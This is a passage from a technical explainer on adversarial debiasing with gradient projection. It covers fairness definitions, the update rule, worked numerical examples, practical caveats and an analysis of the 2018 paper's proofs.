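# Adversarial debiasing with gradient projection: how the method of Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) works and what it guarantees

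## What problem is the method meant to solve?

Adversarial debiasing trains a machine-learning model so that its predictions reveal as little as possible about a sensitive attribute, such as a person's sex or race. It trains two models together: a predictor, which estimates an outcome such as whether a person has a high income, and an adversary, which estimates the sensitive attribute from the predictor's output. Each training step aims to make the predictor more accurate and the adversary less accurate. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) added a correction to this step, called gradient projection, that earlier adversarial methods lack.

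### An income classifier

A classifier is a function that assigns a case to a class based on a description of the case. Fairness researchers often test classifiers on the Adult dataset, which holds 14 facts about each of roughly 48,000 people from a 1994 US census. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020) explain in *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* that the dataset is popular because the task resembles credit scoring and the file records both the true answer and attributes that a lender ought to ignore.

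X stands for a person's features (age, schooling, occupation, weekly work hours and so on), Y for the true label (1 if income is above $50,000, 0 otherwise), and Z for the sensitive attribute, here sex. The predictor uses X to compute a score Ŷ between 0 and 1, which is turned into a yes or no decision by applying a threshold, often 0.5. In logistic regression, one of the simplest models of this kind, the score is a weighted sum of the features, passed through a function that keeps it between 0 and 1. Training finds the weights W.

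A loss measures how wrong the scores are. Cross-entropy, the common choice for yes-or-no questions, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the true answer. A score of 0.9 produces a loss of 0.11 if the person does earn more than $50,000 and 2.30 if not, so cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The average loss over everyone in the training data is the prediction loss, L_P.

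The gradient of L_P, written g, lists for each weight how steeply the loss rises when that weight goes up a little. Together these slopes point in the direction in which the loss grows fastest. Gradient descent therefore moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction,

W ← W − ηg,

where η is the step size. It then recomputes the gradient at the new position and repeats the move, often many thousands of times. In practice most programs estimate g from a small random batch of people at each step, which makes the path noisy but cheap to compute.

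The predictor's loss, L_P, does not measure fairness. If women in the data have high incomes less often than men, then scoring women lower reduces the loss, and gradient descent will tend to find weights that do so. The difference is large in the Adult dataset, where Besse and colleagues found that women had high incomes at 0.36 times the rate of men. They then trained a logistic regression, a decision tree, a gradient boosting model and a neural network on the data, and the ratio was even lower in all four models' predictions.

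### Why deleting the column is not enough

Removing sex from the features does very little, because other features, called proxies, are correlated with sex and can stand in for it. In the Adult dataset, for example, the column for family relationship includes the values "Husband" and "Wife". Even without that column, a model could infer sex from many weaker proxies. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call these ways of predicting the attribute "redundant encodings". They reject "fairness through unawareness", the approach of leaving the attribute out, for this reason.

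Zhang and colleagues cite *A statistical framework for fair predictive algorithms* (Lum and Johndrow, 2016) for the same point. Lum and Johndrow used records of criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, to train a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict re-arrest within two years. They left race out of the inputs, but the scores still differed widely by race, with a much larger share of black defendants above a re-arrest probability of about 0.5. When they first transformed the features to make them statistically independent of race, almost all of the difference disappeared, with little loss of accuracy. But this transformation requires a separate statistical model for each feature, and they had only six features.

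Besse and colleagues removed the sex column from the Adult dataset and retrained three of their models. Accuracy and the ratio between women's and men's rates of positive predictions barely changed. Training on equal numbers of men and women also made little difference. French courts accept as proof of discrimination a test that changes only a person's recorded sex and checks whether the answer changes. This test did not reveal the models' bias, because the other columns carry information about sex and the prediction usually stays the same.

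Setting a lower threshold for women than for men did work. It raised the ratio to about 0.8, the level often used as a legal yardstick, but modestly reduced accuracy and clearly increased false positives among women. It also requires knowing each person's sex when making the decision. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, point out that a recommender system, for instance, often lacks this information about its users. A method that acts during training can use the sensitive attribute Z then and do without it afterwards. Adversarial debiasing is such a method, although Zhang and colleagues note that their predictor usually does get Z as an input.

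### Selection rates and error rates

A classifier's selection rate for a group is the share of the group that receives the positive decision. The false positive rate is the share of members with a true label of 0 who receive it, and the false negative rate is the share of members with a true label of 1 who do not. The true positive rate is one minus the false negative rate.

Zhang and colleagues report the counts for an ordinary logistic regression trained on Adult without debiasing, from which the rates below are calculated. The model classifies 445 of the 5,421 women in the test set (8.2%) and 2,759 of the 10,860 men (25.4%) as earning over $50,000. Its false positive rate is 2.5% for women and 9.2% for men, and its false negative rate is 44.9% for women and 36.7% for men. So the model misses a larger share of the women who earn over $50,000, and wrongly selects a larger share of the men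 who earn less. In *FFB*, a benchmark of fairness methods, Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) found similar gaps between the sexes for an ordinary model over ten runs, of 16.7 percentage points in selection rate and 7.9 points in true positive rate.

In the same test set, 10.9% of the women and 30.0% of the men actually earn over $50,000. Beutel and colleagues give the women's figure as 16.5%, which is inconsistent with their statement that women make up 15% of the high earners, since that share implies about 11%.

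### Three definitions of fairness

Demographic parity requires the prediction to be statistically independent of the sensitive attribute. For every value z of the attribute and every possible prediction ŷ,

P(Ŷ = ŷ | Z = z) = P(Ŷ = ŷ).

For yes-or-no decisions this amounts to equal selection rates.

Equalized odds requires the same independence among people with the same true label:

P(Ŷ = ŷ | Z = z, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = ŷ | Y = y) for every y.

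For decisions, this means equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. Equal opportunity requires the equation to hold at only one chosen value of y. With y = 1, true high earners in each group must have the same chance of being recognized, but false positive rates may differ between groups.

The 2018 paper has a misprint in the sentence defining equalized odds, which requires Ŷ and Z to be independent given Ŷ instead of given Y. Every predictor would meet the condition as printed, because Ŷ cannot vary with Z once Ŷ is known. The formula just below that sentence conditions on Y, as does the original definition by Hardt and colleagues.

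A classifier can satisfy one definition of fairness and violate another. In an invented example, two classifiers, A and B, make decisions about 100 women, of whom 25 earn more than $50,000, and 100 men, of whom 50 do.

| | A: women | A: men | B: women | B: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High earners selected | 20 of 25 | 40 of 50 | 20 of 25 | 40 of 50 |
| Others selected | 15 of 75 | 10 of 50 | 30 of 75 | 10 of 50 |
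| Selection rate | 35% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Classifier A satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity. Classifier B satisfies demographic parity by selecting 15 more women who are not high earners, which violates equalized odds. Both classifiers satisfy equal opportunity for high earners.

No cleverer classifier could have met both demands in full and still been of use. If p is the share of true high earners in a group, the group's selection rate is

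TPR · p + FPR · (1 − p),

with TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates. Under equalized odds both groups share the same TPR and FPR, so their selection rates differ by (TPR − FPR) times the difference in p. For A that is 0.6 × 0.25, or 15 points. The gap closes only if the groups have the same p, or if TPR equals FPR, in which case the decision has nothing to do with income.

Someone therefore has to choose between demographic parity and equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender could satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other, as long as the percentages match. They also object that it rules out the perfect predictor whenever the groups have different rates of positive outcomes. In the invented population, a perfect predictor would select 25% of the women and 50% of the men. Equalized odds always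 permits the perfect predictor, but it assumes that the recorded labels are correct. Lum and Johndrow mention that US police arrest black drug users at several times the rate of white ones, although health officials estimate that the two populations use drugs about equally. A model could satisfy equalized odds exactly on such arrest records and still reproduce their skew.

It also matters whether a definition applies to the score or to the decision. Hardt and colleagues observe that if the score satisfies equalized odds, so does every decision made by thresholding it. But a decision at one threshold can satisfy equalized odds even if the score does not, because two groups can have equal error rates at that threshold and quite different scores on either side of it.

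### Where the adversary came from

The best-known precursor to the adversary is the discriminator in generative adversarial networks, a 2014 technique for producing synthetic data such as images. A generator makes samples, the discriminator estimates whether a sample is real or generated, and training adjusts the generator to make the discriminator err. In the ideal case, the discriminator ends up no more accurate than random guessing.

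Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015; journal version 2016), used an adversary to adapt a network to a new kind of data rather than to generate data. They wanted a network trained on, for example, synthetic images to work on photographs. To the network's inner layers they attached a second classifier that predicts which kind of data an example is. A gradient reversal layer between the two leaves the features unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by a negative number on the backward pass. Ordinary training then improves the second classifier while pushing the inner layers towards features that make its predictions less accurate.

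Edwards and Storkey (2015) applied the adversarial approach to fairness in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, replacing the domain with a sensitive attribute. They name the work of Ganin and colleagues as their inspiration and trace the adversarial idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. Their network first converts each person's data into an inner representation, from which the predictor estimates Y and the adversary guesses the sensitive attribute. They aimed for demographic parity and tested for it on the Adult dataset and on hospital records. Working on the representation was useful in practice because one party could clean the data and another could build any classifier on top.

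Beutel and colleagues, at Google, kept the adversary on the hidden layer, with a reversed gradient, and asked which people it should train on. They showed that training it on people from both income classes corresponds to demographic parity, and training it only on high earners corresponds to equal opportunity for high earners. In most cases, data from as few as 500 people whose sex was known significantly affected the fairness measures. They also observed that requiring an unbiased hidden layer seems stricter than requiring equal outcomes, and may reduce accuracy. If the hidden layer carries no information about sex, nothing computed from it alone can, but an output can be independent of sex even when the layers beneath it encode sex.

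The 2018 method makes the weaker demand, since its adversary sees only the predictor's output layer, the score. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true label Y, so the score helps it predict Z only if the score carries information about Z that Y does not.

Unlike Edwards and Storkey or Beutel and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues gave the adversary the predictor's output. Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer (2016), whom they do not cite, had already trained an adversary on only a classifier's score in *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks*. They wanted a classifier of particle collision debris that did not depend on running conditions, which vary from one recording to the next. They remarked that this task is equivalent to fairness, and proved that if training reaches its ideal solution, the score is both optimal and independent of the unwanted variable. They added that often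 no such solution exists, in which case a weight determines how much accuracy to give up for independence.

The earlier methods have no counterpart to the projection term. Gradient reversal adds a step against the adversary to the predictor's ordinary step, and if the added step is too small, the combined step can still reduce the adversary's loss. Zhang and colleagues first remove the component of the predictor's loss gradient, g, that lies along the adversary's gradient.

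## How does one training step work?

To remove that component, the training program needs the gradients of both losses with respect to the predictor's weights W. It can compute both because the adversary takes the predictor's score Ŷ as input, and changing W changes that score. The adversary's loss L_A therefore depends on W as well as on the adversary's own weights U.

### What the adversary receives

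The choice of fairness definition changes only the adversary's data. For demographic parity, the adversary receives only the predictor's scores, Ŷ. If the scores help it guess people's sex, then score and sex are not independent, which violates demographic parity.

For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true label Y, so it penalizes the predictor only for what the score reveals about sex beyond what the label already reveals. Without the label, the adversary would penalize even a perfect predictor, because perfect scores would equal Y, and Y is correlated with sex in the Adult data, where high earners are more often men. Training would then push the predictor away from the correct answers.

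For equal opportunity, the adversary again receives only Ŷ, but it trains only on examples with Y = y. If y = 1, only high earners contribute to L_A, while everyone still contributes to L_P.

The adversary does not receive the features X. The score is a function of X, so a capable adversary that had X could predict the protected attribute just as well without the score.

The adversary must also receive the predictor's score rather than its decision. A small change in a weight might move someone's score from 0.62 to 0.63 without changing the decision from yes. The slope of the decision with respect to W is therefore zero almost everywhere, so h, the gradient of L_A with respect to W, would be zero too. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues specify the predictor's output layer as the adversary's input. *Adversarial Mitigation*, in the user guide for the open-source fairness library Fairlearn,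 also warns against ending the predictor with a discrete prediction.

An adversary can still base its predictions mainly on yes-or-no decisions. Zhang and colleagues' adversary for the Adult data multiplies the log-odds of the score by a learnable factor of at least 1. A factor of 10 turns a score of 0.6 into 0.98 and a score of 0.4 into 0.02. These values are close to a yes or no, but they still change smoothly with the original score.

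### The update rule

One training step runs as follows.

1. Take a random batch of people from the training data, with X, Y and Z for each.
2. Compute their scores with the predictor, and the average prediction loss L_P.
3. Feed the scores (and Y, for equalized odds) to the adversary, and compute its average loss L_A.
4. Compute the gradient of L_A with respect to U, and the gradients g of L_P and h of L_A with respect to W.
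5. Compute the projection term, proj_h(g) = (g·h / |h|²) h, or set it to zero if h is zero.
6. Update the adversary by ordinary gradient descent on L_A.
7. Update the predictor: W ← W − η[g − proj_h(g) − αh].

Here g·h is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries, and |h| is the length of h. If the dot product is positive, the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, so a step that lowers L_P also lowers L_A. Learning to predict income would then help the adversary guess sex.

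The first term in the bracket, g, is the gradient of the prediction loss, and using it alone would give ordinary gradient descent. Subtracting proj_h(g) leaves only the part of g at right angles to h, and a small step along that part barely changes the adversary's loss, L_A. Because the rule subtracts the whole bracket, the last term, −αh, moves the weights by +ηαh, which works against the adversary by increasing L_A.

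Zhang and colleagues argue that both corrections are necessary. Without the projection, the predictor can help the adversary. With the projection but not the last term, the predictor never works against the adversary, and noise in the gradients will probably make it help anyway. The adversary weight α sets how strongly the predictor works against the adversary. *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery* (2025), which applies adversarial debiasing to predicting numerical outcomes, reports that when α is too low, the model reduces its prediction error without effectively removing the bias.

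Only the predictor is updated to increase L_A, while the adversary is still updated to decrease it. Raff and Sylvester (2018) explain in *Gradient Reversal Against Discrimination* that if the adversary's own layers were also trained to give wrong answers, the network could learn to identify the sensitive attribute very well and then invert the answer just before outputting it. The information would still be there for the predictor to use.

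### A direction among weights

The vector h has one entry for each weight of the predictor and gives the change in the weights that would increase the adversary's loss fastest. The projection changes only the next update to the weights and does not edit anyone's features or scores. It is easy to mistake h for a direction in the data, especially in a logistic regression, where each feature has exactly one weight and the entries of h therefore correspond to features.

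The program also recomputes h at every step, and h changes whenever the predictor changes, the adversary learns or a new batch arrives. The rule does not keep W itself at right angles to any fixed direction, so a later step can move W in a direction that an earlier step avoided.

Some other debiasing methods work with a fixed direction in the data, and one experiment in the 2018 paper also uses such a direction, which can cause confusion. The experiment is on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. Zhang and colleagues find a "gender direction" among the word vectors and use each answer's component along it as the sensitive attribute Z, which the adversary must predict. This projection is separate from the projection of gradients in step 5.

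### A worked example

Suppose the predictor has two weights, with h = (2, 0) and α = 0.25, so only the first weight affects the adversary's loss. For a small step, a loss changes by approximately the dot product of its gradient and the change in the weights. Ordinary descent changes the weights by −ηg, so it changes L_A by about −η(g·h).

Let g = (1, 2). Gradient reversal, a simpler update that omits the projection, uses g − αh = (0.5, 2). Its dot product with h is 1, so L_A falls by η. The term −αh reduces how much the predictor's learning helps the adversary, but is too small here to cancel that help.

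The projected update first removes proj_h(g) = (1, 0), which leaves (0, 2), and then subtracts αh to give (−0.5, 2). Its dot product with h is now −1, so L_A rises by η. The predictor still improves, though more slowly than with gradient reversal.

Now let g = (−1, 2). Learning the task already makes the adversary worse, because g and h point in broadly opposite directions. Gradient reversal uses (−1.5, 2) and raises L_A by 3η. The projection removes (−1, 0), the component of g that was making the adversary worse, and the update is again (−0.5, 2). L_A then rises by only η, and L_P falls by 4.5η instead of 5.5η.

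| Update | g = (1, 2): L_A | g = (1, 2): L_P | g = (−1, 2): L_A | g = (−1, 2): L_P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary descent | −2η | −5η | +2η | −5η |
| Gradient reversal | −η | −4.5η | +3η | −5.5η |
| Projected update | +η | −3.5η | +η | −4.5η |

In the second case, the projected update does worse on both losses than either gradient reversal or ordinary descent without debiasing.

### What holds for every gradient

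The projected update raised L_A by the same amount in both cases, and this is no accident of the numbers. Write u for the bracket in step 7. The dot product of h with the projection term is

h · proj_h(g) = (g·h / |h|²)(h·h) = g·h,

so

h·u = g·h − g·h − α|h|² = −α|h|².

Ignoring terms in η² and higher, the step changes the adversary's loss L_A by −η(h·u), which equals +ηα|h|² whatever g is. In the example, |h|² is 4 and α is 0.25, so the loss rises by about η.

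The predictor has no such protection. The same calculation for its own loss gives a change of

−η[|g|² − (g·h)²/|h|² − α(g·h)].

The first two terms in the bracket are the squared length of what remains of g after the projection, so their sum cannot be negative. But when g·h is positive, the third term can outweigh them and make L_P rise. With g = (1, 0.5) in the example above, L_P rises by 0.25η, whereas gradient reversal would have lowered it by 0.75η. If g points exactly along h, the projection removes all of g, and the step only moves the predictor's weights in the direction that increases the adversary's loss.

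Writing out the projection term also shows how close the rule is to gradient reversal:

u = g − (α + g·h/|h|²) h.

This is gradient reversal with a weight that adapts at every step. The effective weight is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 in the first example and 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 in the second. When the weight is negative, the update still raises the adversary's loss, but by less than ordinary descent would have.

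Gradient reversal with a fixed weight α also avoids helping the adversary, provided that α is at least g·h/|h|². The projection automatically adds this threshold to the weight, which matters most when α is small relative to the threshold. Raff and Sylvester use gradient reversal on a hidden layer without a projection. They set their weight to 100 and report that anything from 50 to 2,000 performs equivalently. With gradients like those in the first example, a projection would change a weight of 100 to 100.5.

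A very large fixed weight, however, may push the classifier towards giving everyone the same answer. On the Adult data, Raff and Sylvester's classifier had an accuracy of 75.4% and showed no measurable difference in average prediction between the sexes. It also always gave similar people identical predictions. A model that answered "low income" for everyone would produce much the same figures, since about three quarters of the people in the dataset are not high earners.

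The predictor can raise L_A without removing information about the sensitive attribute. About two thirds of the people in the Adult test set are men, so an adversary that ignores the score and always predicts this proportion has a cross-entropy loss of about 0.64. The predictor can push the loss above that level only by making the adversary confidently wrong, and scores that systematically mislead one adversary would inform another that reversed its guesses. In *Ethical Adversaries*, Delobelle, Temple and colleagues (2020) raise this objection to gradient reversal and warn that, in the worst case, the shared layers still learn to predict the sensitive attribute. The projected update has the same weakness because it also raises the current adversary's loss. The method relies on the adversary to correct its own mistakes, and the two models may or may not then converge.

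### Projecting only when the gradients conflict

One-sided projection would avoid the loss in the second example. It removes the component of g along h only when g·h is positive. It would give the same update as projection in the first example and the same update as gradient reversal in the second, so L_A would rise by at least ηα|h|² in every case.

Researchers developed this kind of projection for other problems. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018) used it in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* to help a network learn a series of tasks without forgetting the earlier ones. A-GEM keeps a small memory of old examples and, at each step, takes the dot product of the new task's gradient and the gradient on a random batch from that memory. If the dot product is negative, the step would raise the loss on the old tasks, so A-GEM removes the conflicting component with the formula from step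 5. Otherwise it uses the new gradient unchanged, which allows new learning to improve the old tasks too. A-GEM has no counterpart to the term −αh, so it is meant to keep the old loss from rising but not to lower it.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, introduce PCGrad, which trains one network on several tasks at once. When two tasks' gradients conflict, PCGrad removes from each its component along the other, so neither task has priority. With −αh as the second gradient in the first example, PCGrad raises L_A by 0.8η and lowers L_P by 4η. The 2018 rule gives fairness priority by correcting only g, and it raises L_A by η and lowers L_P by 3.5η. PCGrad can also be written as adaptive weighting. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022) proves that it is equivalent to rescaling the tasks' losses by factors that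 change from step to step.

Dynamic barrier gradient descent, a 2021 method for problems in which one loss has priority over another, falls between one-sided projection and the 2018 rule. It chooses the direction closest to g that lowers the priority loss at no less than a set rate. *Stochastic Nonconvex Bilevel Optimization* (Cortild et al., 2026) gives the formula. With −L_A as the priority loss, the weight on h is α + g·h/|h|², as in the 2018 rule, but is set to zero whenever that value is negative. The barrier method therefore makes L_A rise at a rate of at least α|h|², while the 2018 rule makes it rise at exactly that rate. In the second example, the barrier method would use ordinary descent.

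*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) later applied one-sided projection to language models, for the case where a company lets customers fine-tune a safety-trained model on their own data, some of which may be harmful. Each step compares the gradient of the customer's task with a gradient that preserves the model's safe behavior. If the two conflict, the method projects the customer's gradient and then adds a multiple of the safety gradient. Replacing the safety loss with −L_A gives the one-sided form of the 2018 update.

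SafeGrad worked well when a quarter of the customer's data was harmful. Gemma-3-4B gave unsafe answers to 53.8% of harmful prompts after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.2% with SafeGrad, with almost no change in accuracy on the customer's task. Mixing safety examples into the data reduced the unsafe rate only to 37.5%. But SafeGrad also uses a richer safety loss than that baseline, so the difference between them may not be due to the projection alone. At this level of harmful data, Yi and colleagues measured a cosine of −0.05 between the customer's gradient and the safety gradient, so the component of the customer's gradient along the safety gradient was about a twentieth of its full length.

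*NeuronGuard* (2026) describes a variant for the same setting that randomly picks which of the two conflicting gradients to correct, so that it does not always favor the same objective. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, instead project regardless of sign, as the 2018 rule does. To stop models from refusing harmless requests that look risky, they take the gradients for such requests and remove the components along ten directions typical of training on harmful requests.

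### Why the first-order result weakens in practice

According to Zhang and colleagues, the projection term keeps the predictor from taking any step that would help the adversary. The calculation above supports this for exact gradients, very small steps and plain gradient descent, but real training departs from all three conditions.

The slope of L_A can change during a step. The second-order term in the expansion is ½η² times the curvature of L_A in the direction of the step, multiplied by the squared length of u. For the projected update (−0.5, 2), if L_A has a second derivative of −1 along the second weight, the full change in L_A is η − 2η², so L_A falls for any step size above 0.5. If α were zero, the first-order term would be zero, and any downward curvature along the step would be enough to make L_A fall.

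Some methods correct this error after each step. *Model Compression with Exact Budget Constraints via Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) also uses a projection that leaves only a second-order error, then moves the weights back to the exact constraint. The 2018 rule doesn't include this correction, so it depends on small steps or a sufficiently large α.

Minibatches cause a different problem because the program projects against an estimate of h. Suppose the true h is (2, 0) and g is (1, 2), as before, but a small batch yields the estimate (1, −1). The projected update becomes (1.25, 1.75). Based on the batch estimate, L_A should rise by 0.5η, but it falls by 2.5η. Ordinary descent would have lowered it by only 2η, so the projection made the update worse by removing the wrong component.

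Such errors do not simply average out. Hsieh, Thornton and colleagues (2024), in *Careful with that Scalpel*, point out that a projection is not linear in the gradient one projects against, so the average of many noisy projections differs from the projection on the true gradient. They consider the extreme case in which random noise in that gradient is much larger than the gradient itself. In a model with p weights, the projection then removes on average only 1/p of the gradient being projected. For a predictor with 100 weights that is 1% of g, so the 2018 rule would in effect become gradient reversal with the fixed weight α. Their calculation assumes that the noise is equally strong in all directions and unrelated to the gradient being projected, but errors in g and h from the same batch may well be related.

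Hsieh and colleagues instead project against a moving average of recent gradients, which is less noisy. This clearly improved results in their experiments, while standard methods without the average often performed much like a plain weighted sum of the losses. But they were not training against an adversary, and an average of past values of h would lag behind one that keeps learning.

The noise probably matters most when the method is close to its goal. As the score becomes less useful to the adversary, the true h shrinks towards zero, and the batch estimate is increasingly noise. The adaptive weight has |h|² in its denominator, and *On the Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Nonconvex Simple Bilevel Optimization* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the corresponding weight in the barrier method can grow without limit as the gradient vanishes. The projection term never becomes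 longer than g, but its direction becomes almost arbitrary. Cortild and colleagues add a small positive constant to the denominator, which would make the projection shrink to zero as h does. Zhang and colleagues cover only the case where h is exactly zero.

The third departure is the optimizer. Zhang and colleagues trained both models with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight separately. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) explains that Adam keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. If Adam receives the projected update instead of an ordinary gradient, as Yu and colleagues recommend for PCGrad, this division can undo the projection.

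The earlier example doesn't show this effect because h lies along a single axis. With h = (1, 1), g = (3, 1) and α = 0.25, the projected update is (0.75, −1.25), which raises L_A by 0.5η. If Adam divides the first weight's update by 0.5 and the second's by 2.5, the step becomes (1.5, −0.5), and L_A falls by η. Adam's running average of gradients adds another error because it includes updates projected against earlier values of h. Applying the projection to Adam's finished step would restore the first-order result.

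Chen and colleagues measured the effect of this rescaling for their own projection with AdamW, a close relative of Adam. In three language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, the rescaling restored only a little of what the projection had removed. The component in the ten unwanted directions was 3.6% to 4.7% of the length of the rescaled gradient, 84% to 89% less than without the projection. However, those directions stayed fixed throughout training, whereas the 2018 rule projects against a single direction that changes at every step.

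## What do the proofs guarantee, and what do they assume?

The first-order result covers a single step. Zhang and colleagues also prove three propositions about the end of training. Proposition 1 shows that if both models converge, the adversary predicts no better with the score than without it. Propositions 2 and 3 show that if this is true of even the best possible adversary, the score satisfies demographic parity or equalized odds. These two fairness proofs are sound and need only a few facts about entropy, but the optimization proof for Proposition 1 assumes conditions that fail even for logistic regression.

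### The adversary's baseline

The entropy of the sensitive attribute,

H(Z) = −Σ P(Z = z) log P(Z = z),

is the average cross-entropy loss of a guesser who knows how common each value of Z is and nothing else. For the Adult test set, this is the earlier figure of about 0.64, or 0.636 more exactly. The conditional entropy H(Z|Ŷ) is the average loss of a guesser who also knows how common each value is among people with each score. It never exceeds H(Z), and equals it only when the score and the attribute are independent. The gap between them is the mutual information,

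I(Z; Ŷ) = H(Z) − H(Z|Ŷ).

No adversary that sees only the score can get its loss below H(Z|Ŷ). Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, derive this by splitting the loss in two. One part is H(Z|Ŷ). The other is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the adversary's, which is zero if they match and positive otherwise. Every adversary's loss is therefore

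L_A = H(Z) − I(Z; Ŷ) + the adversary's own error.

The best possible adversary predicts sex as well as the score allows, so its loss is H(Z) minus the mutual information between the score and sex. A weaker adversary has a higher loss, which makes the score look less revealing than it is. A loss of exactly H(Z) can therefore mean either that the score carries no information about sex, or that the adversary's error raises the loss by as much as that information could lower it.

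### From a fooled adversary to a fair score

Proposition 2 assumes that the protected attribute Z is discrete, that the adversary receives only the score Ŷ and has reached the lowest loss any function of Ŷ allows, and that this loss equals H(Z), the entropy of Z. The proof is by contradiction. If Ŷ and Z were dependent, H(Z|Ŷ) would be lower than H(Z), and an adversary that predicted the true probabilities of Z given Ŷ would have a loss below the assumed minimum. Ŷ and Z must therefore be independent, which is demographic parity.

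Proposition 3 repeats the argument with the true label known. The baseline becomes H(Z|Y), which is 0.611 in the Adult test set, because the label alone gives some information about sex. If the best adversary that sees both score and label cannot get its loss below this baseline, the score satisfies equalized odds. The paper has no proposition for equal opportunity, but one follows from applying the argument for Proposition 2 only to people with Y = y.

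Both propositions require exact equality, and real training only gets close. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, shows how close is close enough. If a share π of the people are women, then for any decision based on the score, the gap in selection rates between the sexes is at most

√( I(Z; Ŷ) / (2π(1 − π)) ).

If one third of the people are women, the gap is at most 1.5 times the square root of the mutual information. To guarantee a gap under one percentage point, the best adversary's loss must be within about 0.00004 of H(Z).

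Even a large gap in selection rates barely lowers the adversary's loss. The undebiased logistic regression has a gap of 17 percentage points, yet an adversary that saw only the model's decisions could lower its loss from 0.636 to 0.613 at best. A flat training curve near 0.64 is therefore weak evidence of demographic parity, so comparing the selection rates directly is better.

### What a limited adversary can secure

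Zhang and colleagues note that their results also hold for adversaries from a restricted class, but the guarantee then covers only the relationships between the score and Z that this class can detect. In their example, the adversary fits a straight line by least squares. If the score doesn't improve its prediction of Z, the score has no linear relationship with Z (after conditioning on Y, in the case of equalized odds).

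The score can still depend heavily on sex. Suppose every woman has a score of 0.5, while half of the men score 0.2 and the other half 0.8. The average is 0.5 for both sexes, so the best straight line for predicting sex from the score is flat, and a logistic adversary also learns to give the score no weight. But the score identifies everyone's sex, and a threshold of 0.6 would select half of the men and none of the women.

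Xu and colleagues generalize this idea as usable information, which is the largest reduction in loss that a given class of models can obtain from an input. Enlarging the class never raises the best achievable loss. If two variables are independent, the usable information is zero for every class, but zero for one class does not imply independence. For linear models with Gaussian errors, usable information equals the variance of the attribute times R², the share of that variance explained. In the extreme case, an encrypted message has high mutual information with the plans it describes but almost no usable information for a reader without the key. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about representations that encode a label in a highly nonlinear form.

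This theory also helps answer whether a more complex predictor needs a more complex adversary, which Zhang and colleagues leave open. The best adversary depends only on how the scores are distributed in each group, so a neural network and a logistic regression with the same score distributions have the same best adversary. Because the score is a single number, it is also easy to build an adversary that can fit almost any curve. This is harder when the adversary takes a hidden layer as input.

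The adversary in the 2018 Adult experiment is weaker than Proposition 3 assumes. It sharpens the score into a value s between 0 and 1, then estimates the log-odds of sex as a weighted sum of s, sy and s(1 − y), plus a constant. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell intend it to be able to learn any function of the label and the decision. When s is close to 0, however, so are all three terms, and the adversary makes nearly the same estimate for everyone who is rejected, whatever their label. But among the people the debiased model rejects, women make up 39% of the low earners and 16% of the high earners. If s were exactly 0 or 1, the best adversary of this form would have a loss of 0.623 on the published test counts, worse than the 0.611 achievable from the label alone. Giving the adversary a separate constant for each label would fix this.

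Even a linear adversary can help show whether debiasing is reducing bias. *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery* considers an adversary that predicts the predictor's errors by linear regression. Its loss is the total squared error minus the part that the regression explains. So if two models have the same total squared error, the one with the higher adversary loss has the smaller bias. This doesn't follow if their total squared errors differ, because the adversary's loss can also rise when the predictor makes larger errors.

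### Proposition 1, step by step

Propositions 2 and 3 assume that the adversary gains nothing from the predictor's score, and Proposition 1 is meant to show that training leads to this result. Proposition 1 assumes that the adversary's loss L_A is convex in the adversary's weights U, concave in the predictor's weights W, and continuously differentiable. It also assumes that the predictor gives everyone the same score at some weights W₀, and that at some weights U₀ the adversary's prediction doesn't depend on the score and is the best possible without it. Finally, it assumes that the two models converge to some weights W* and U*.

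The proof is a chain of inequalities that ends where it begins:

1. L_A(W*, U₀) ≥ L_A(W*, U*). The adversary has converged and its loss is convex in U, so no other U does better against W*.
2. L_A(W*, U*) ≥ L_A(W₀, U*). The predictor has converged and the loss is concave in W, so no other W gives this adversary a higher loss.
3. L_A(W₀, U*) ≥ L_A(W₀, U₀). Against a constant score, ignoring the score is optimal.
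4. L_A(W₀, U₀) = L_A(W*, U₀). An adversary that ignores the score has the same loss whatever the predictor does.

All the quantities must therefore be equal. In particular, L_A(W*, U*) = L_A(W*, U₀), so the adversary does no better with the score than without it.

The assumptions of the two propositions are hard to satisfy together. Proposition 2 requires an adversary flexible enough to find any dependence, but Proposition 1 requires a loss that is convex in the adversary's weights, which a neural network does not have. An adversary that takes a weighted sum of many fixed functions of the score could satisfy both requirements, but Proposition 1 would still require its condition on the predictor's weights.

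### Why the concavity condition fails

Zhang and colleagues concede in a footnote that most uses of neural networks do not meet their assumptions, and argue that proofs of this kind need concavity. The concavity condition also fails for models much simpler than neural networks.

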